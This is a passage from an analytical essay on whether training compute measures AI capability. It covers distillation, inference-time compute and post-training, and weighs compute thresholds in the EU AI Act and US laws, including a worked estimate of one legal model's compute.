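| Also the teacher's training | 6.9 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 0.7 times |

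So the saving falls from 60,000-fold to less than threefold, and disappears if all of the teacher's compute is counted. The LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that the teacher's pre-training took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would make the two totals almost equal.

Counting all of the teacher's compute toward one small model is a little unfair, since DeepSeek can use the teacher for other things and reuse its examples. A company that already has both models needs 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP for the next step, but that figure doesn't measure how much computation produced the ability.

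The match between the two models was also limited to mathematics. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the distilled model scored 61.1% and the larger one 71.1%, a gap that would be missed if they were compared only on mathematics. The distilled model also did slightly worse than Alibaba's own version of the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 62.0%.

Distillation still makes training compute a much less reliable measure of capability. In the same study, distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's AIME score from 10% to 50.4% and its GPQA score from 30.4% to 49.0%, while adding only about 0.1% to the model's own training compute. That estimate relies on a guess at the number of tokens, but ten times as many would have added only about 1%. Two models with nearly the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in capability, because the compute used to train the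 teacher isn't counted in the student's total.

Comparing models of equal size can exaggerate the benefit of distilling long reasoning. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same questions both briefly and with long reasoning, then trained student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each kind of answer. At a given size, the students trained on reasoning usually did better, but their examples were 5 to 20 times longer and so required more compute.

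At equal compute, a larger student model trained on short answers usually did as well as or better than a smaller one trained on long reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers used a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student and matched its performance. Long reasoning was worth the extra compute mainly on open-ended questions, for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

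### Compute spent on answers

A developer can also raise scores without further training by letting the model work longer on each answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, much as capability does with training compute.

This suggests a way to combine the two. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, describe a proposal by Villalobos and Atkinson that inference compute multiplies training compute. Doubling one and halving the other would leave performance unchanged. On a log scale, multiplication becomes addition:

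capability = k × (log(training compute) + log(inference compute)) + b

The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in training. If it writes 100,000 tokens before answering instead of 1,000, its inference compute rises from 1.4 × 10^14 to 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. By this rule, its answer should then be as good as one from a model trained with 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP that writes only 1,000 tokens.

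The trade-off probably holds only over a limited range, and for some tasks much more than others. Thinking for longer may help a model find a proof, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Longer output can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones.

Inference compute also complicates the estimate of algorithmic progress. When a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the best one. Newer models often reason at length, and the formula includes the resulting gain in b, as if it came from better methods alone. Some of the apparent sixfold saving in training compute therefore comes from using more compute each time a user asks a question.

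### Barak's estimate after reinforcement learning

These changes weaken Barak's argument that more than 99.9% of a model's intelligence comes from pre-training because pre-training accounts for more than 99.9% of the training steps. Epoch AI says that until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so pre-training's share was about 99%. In Epoch AI's illustration of the newer approach, that share is about 91%.

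Pre-training's share of training compute could fall much further. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning models is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a tenth of the pre-training total would match it in four months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that such growth could continue for little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the budget.

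Even if we knew the exact share, we would learn little about where the intelligence comes from. In the illustration, using $2 million of post-training differently replaced $180 million of pre-training. Barak could fairly reply that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which pre-training provides. That makes pre-training necessary, but it doesn't show what percentage of the intelligence comes from it.

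### Whether the best models still need the most compute

Defenders of compute can accept most of this and still argue that reaching the frontier takes a lot of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) finds that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences among frontier models. Company-specific methods matter more across the whole market, where they explain 14–18% of the differences. Among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others.

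Mertens measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the broad academic test MMLU. This choice may make compute look more important, because the main advantage of bigger models is that they know more. Frontier compute also grew about 5,000-fold over the period his data covers, so it would be surprising if compute didn't explain most of the improvement.

Compute explains much less of the progress in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models from that period, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. By Ho and colleagues' formula, three times the compute adds 0.18 units, but o3 is 0.91 units above GPT-4, so compute for the final training run accounts for at most about a fifth of the gain. Some models trained with far more compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat their rivals.

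The defence is stronger if it counts all the compute a developer uses. According to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or answering users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, which took less compute to train. So OpenAI may have needed more compute to discover how to train GPT-5 with less. But this supports using total research compute to judge a company's strength, not using a model's training compute to measure its intelligence.

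Better methods may also need large training runs before they save much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small Transformers with and without various improvements and found that most of them saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older network design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

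The benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, the trend gives a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's also helps more at larger scales, and adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress on a log scale.

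The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The paper warns that its exact multipliers could be sensitive to the scaling trend for LSTMs. But if the pattern is right, better methods raise k as well as b, and algorithmic progress has no single yearly rate. Over a decade, the gain would have been less than a hundredfold for developers with small budgets and thousands of times for those with the largest.

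The result also undermines an argument that the advantage of big spenders will fade. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which shares a lead author with the scaling experiments, argues that each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. By its formula, a developer with a fixed budget falls furthest behind after a little over three years and then starts to catch up. But the calculation assumes that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 each year for every developer, whatever their budget. If small developers gain much less, they will catch up more slowly, if at all.

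### Missing figures

Researchers can't settle these questions without knowing how much compute developers use, which developers have mostly not disclosed for the closed models of 2026. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the whole field depends on a value of k taken from one company's models, because only those families had enough data. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't properly check the prediction without reliable compute figures for both models.

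Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because developers would also have to agree on what to count. Ho and colleagues think it possible that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, o3's own training run leaves out some of the computation behind its abilities. Epoch AI raises the same problem for models that learn from text written by a larger model. Two developers could use the same training method and honestly report very different totals, depending on whether they included the larger model's computation.

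## Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used training compute to decide which AI developers must meet extra safety duties, even though outsiders often don't know the figures and developers don't agree on what to count. A threshold used this way only has to pick out the models that a regulator should look at more closely, so it doesn't have to show how intelligent they are.

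### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the time.

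A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the FLOP threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. The provider can then contest the presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model does not present such a risk.

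The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the model's forms of input and output, its benchmark results and its number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

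The European Commission uses a second, lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and give examples of models that the threshold would misclassify. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

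### The American thresholds

The American laws use a number ten times as high as the European threshold for systemic risk.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Notify the government, share safety test results, report on security | Revoked in January 2025 |
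| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so compute is only part of the test. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the source for New York's starting date.

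The federal order also covered hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a reporting rule for large computing clusters capable of speeds above 10^20 operations per second.

Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model, which puts it above the European threshold and below all the American ones. None of these thresholds corresponds to a known sharp increase in danger.

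### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds mainly on practical grounds. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so a regulator can learn about a model before it is built, when nobody can test its capabilities yet. The calculation is inexpensive, and the company that rents out the chips can help confirm the total without learning the model's details.

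Training cost also rises roughly with compute, so a compute threshold keeps the regulatory burden on developers who can afford it. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is far more than most universities or small firms would spend on one model.

Some of these advantages are weaker in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that current rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that there is no standard way to count compute. They recommended leaving out fine-tuning, but an explanatory passage in the EU Act includes it, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far above the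 threshold, but not for one close to it.

They accept that capability evaluations and direct estimates of risk would be better guides to danger, but these are much harder to obtain.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why compute should not determine whether a system is acceptable. In other industries, that decision can rest on a stated level of risk. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A FLOP count does not show how likely harm is, because two models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could differ greatly in what they can do, who can use them and how well their developers have secured them.

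They would ideally base decisions on estimates of risk, but think current estimates are too unreliable. They therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, such as a level of skill in biology above which a developer must add safeguards, and using risk estimates to help set those thresholds. Compute would be used only to identify which models to test, and perhaps to justify some precautions in the meantime. This seems right, and the European rules mostly follow it, since they do not ban a model for crossing 10^25 FLOP.

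### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker concludes that the compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also observed that no model then in use met the threshold in the American order, so the order addressed hypothetical future dangers instead of the harms of existing systems.

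Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misdescribes both the purpose of thresholds and the laws that use them. A first filter only needs dangerous abilities to be more common above the threshold than below it, and doesn't need to predict which ability will appear at 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that no model has reached yet isn't necessarily a mistake either, if the aim is to have rules ready before such models arrive.

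Her point about rapid change has held up better. Heim and Koessler expected better methods to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. Another defence, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, since it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Distillation and longer reasoning at the time of use have also made a model's own training compute less informative.

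Despite their dispute, Hooker's critics and allies recommend some of the same remedies. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker worked, is based on her essay and suggests thresholds that change over time, additional measures and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users.

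### Whether data would be a better guide

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should pay more attention to the data a model learns from. A small model trained on the right data can beat a much larger one at a particular task. In the paper's example, models must mark the part of a picture that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

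This is good evidence that size can be misleading, but it concerns one narrow task, and the European threshold applies to general-purpose models. Another of their examples is weaker. They report that researchers improved accuracy on an image-labelling test while cutting computation by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion FLOP. Those totals are far too small to be training compute. They measure the computation needed to label a single picture, so they are weak evidence about a training threshold.

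Training compute already reflects the amount of data but not its content. Training on a trillion tokens of recipes or of virology can take the same compute, and Gupta and colleagues are right that the difference in content matters for safety. But judging content requires access to the data and knowledge of which parts are dangerous, so it is a poor replacement for compute as a quick first check. It would work better as a second check, and the EU's criteria for designating models already mention data quality.

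The protein model ESM3 shows how the type of training data can matter more than the amount of compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it for its advanced ability to design proteins, even though its training took only 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. ESM3 would have crossed a separate threshold in the revoked American order, which was set at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A lower threshold for a sensitive field keeps the convenience of measuring compute while taking some account of the data.

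### False positives and false negatives

A compute threshold works like a medical screening test, an inexpensive way to select which people doctors should examine more closely. A false positive is a model above the threshold that doesn't need close oversight, and a false negative is a model below it that does.

Suppose that 200 models are on the market and 10 of them need close oversight. These invented figures show what two thresholds might do:

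| Threshold | Models flagged | Correctly flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Fewer than a quarter of the models flagged by the lower threshold need examination. The lower threshold finds two more of the models that do, but also adds 26 false positives. It is therefore better if missing a model that needs examination is more than 13 times as bad as examining one unnecessarily.

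A false positive makes the provider spend money on evaluations, security and paperwork, and takes up the regulator's time. This expense could discourage smaller companies, but a provider can contest the classification. A false negative may let a dangerous model reach users without the required evaluation. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm could be enormous, which favours a fairly low threshold.

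That conclusion depends on what happens to flagged models. If crossing the threshold meant a ban, each false positive could deprive people of a useful product, and a low threshold would be much harder to defend.

Nobody knows the real error rates of compute thresholds, partly because there is no agreed list of models that need oversight. If regulators evaluate only the models above a threshold, they also can't learn how many models it misses, just as doctors who examine only people who test positive can't learn how many cases the test missed. A regulator could reduce this problem by evaluating a random sample of models below the threshold.

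### Counting the compute in one model

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, compare their model's training compute with the European threshold. Thomson Reuters built the model for legal, tax and news work by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba. The company calculated the compute for each stage of its own training from chip time. The largest stage used 128 chips for about 12 days at 85% of their peak speed:

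128 × 1,021,968 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.85 = 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

All the stages together took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 5% of the threshold, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is exempt from the stricter duties. Their total includes the computation that other models used to grade Thomson's answers, but leaves out Alibaba's pre-training of the base model on which Thomson was built.

The missing amount is probably much larger than the reported one. The base model uses 17 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3, the usual rule gives 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding Thomson's own training brings the total to 3.5 × 10^24, nearly eight times the published figure. The total would still be below the threshold unless pre-training used more than about 94 trillion tokens. The company's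 conclusion is therefore probably correct, but its published total isn't enough to show it.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. With the assumed 30 trillion tokens, a third is about 10^24 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters used less than that. But Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply when the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters used about 14 times that. Its legal position could therefore depend on whether it can estimate Alibaba's compute.

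A compute threshold may also miss capable models. Thomson probably falls below the threshold, yet it averaged 78.5% on the company's own tests, compared with 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a strong commercial model, and 73.0% for the base model. The tests cover a broad set of tasks, but they give a lot of weight to law, and Thomson was much worse than Opus at coding.

### Reviewing the European number

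The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

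LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Work on the criteria for systemic risk was a lower priority. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission still had not committed to a change by April, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

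Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise as developers use more compute, or it will capture many models that are no longer among the most advanced. If it is meant to identify models with a particular dangerous ability, it may have to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler add that society may learn to cope with some risks, which would be a reason to raise it. The Commission's stated aim of capturing the most advanced models favours a higher threshold. But the duties exist because of the risks, and a higher threshold would miss more of the efficient models that can also pose those risks.

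The official text of the EU AI Act still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026. Amendments that took effect that day left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.
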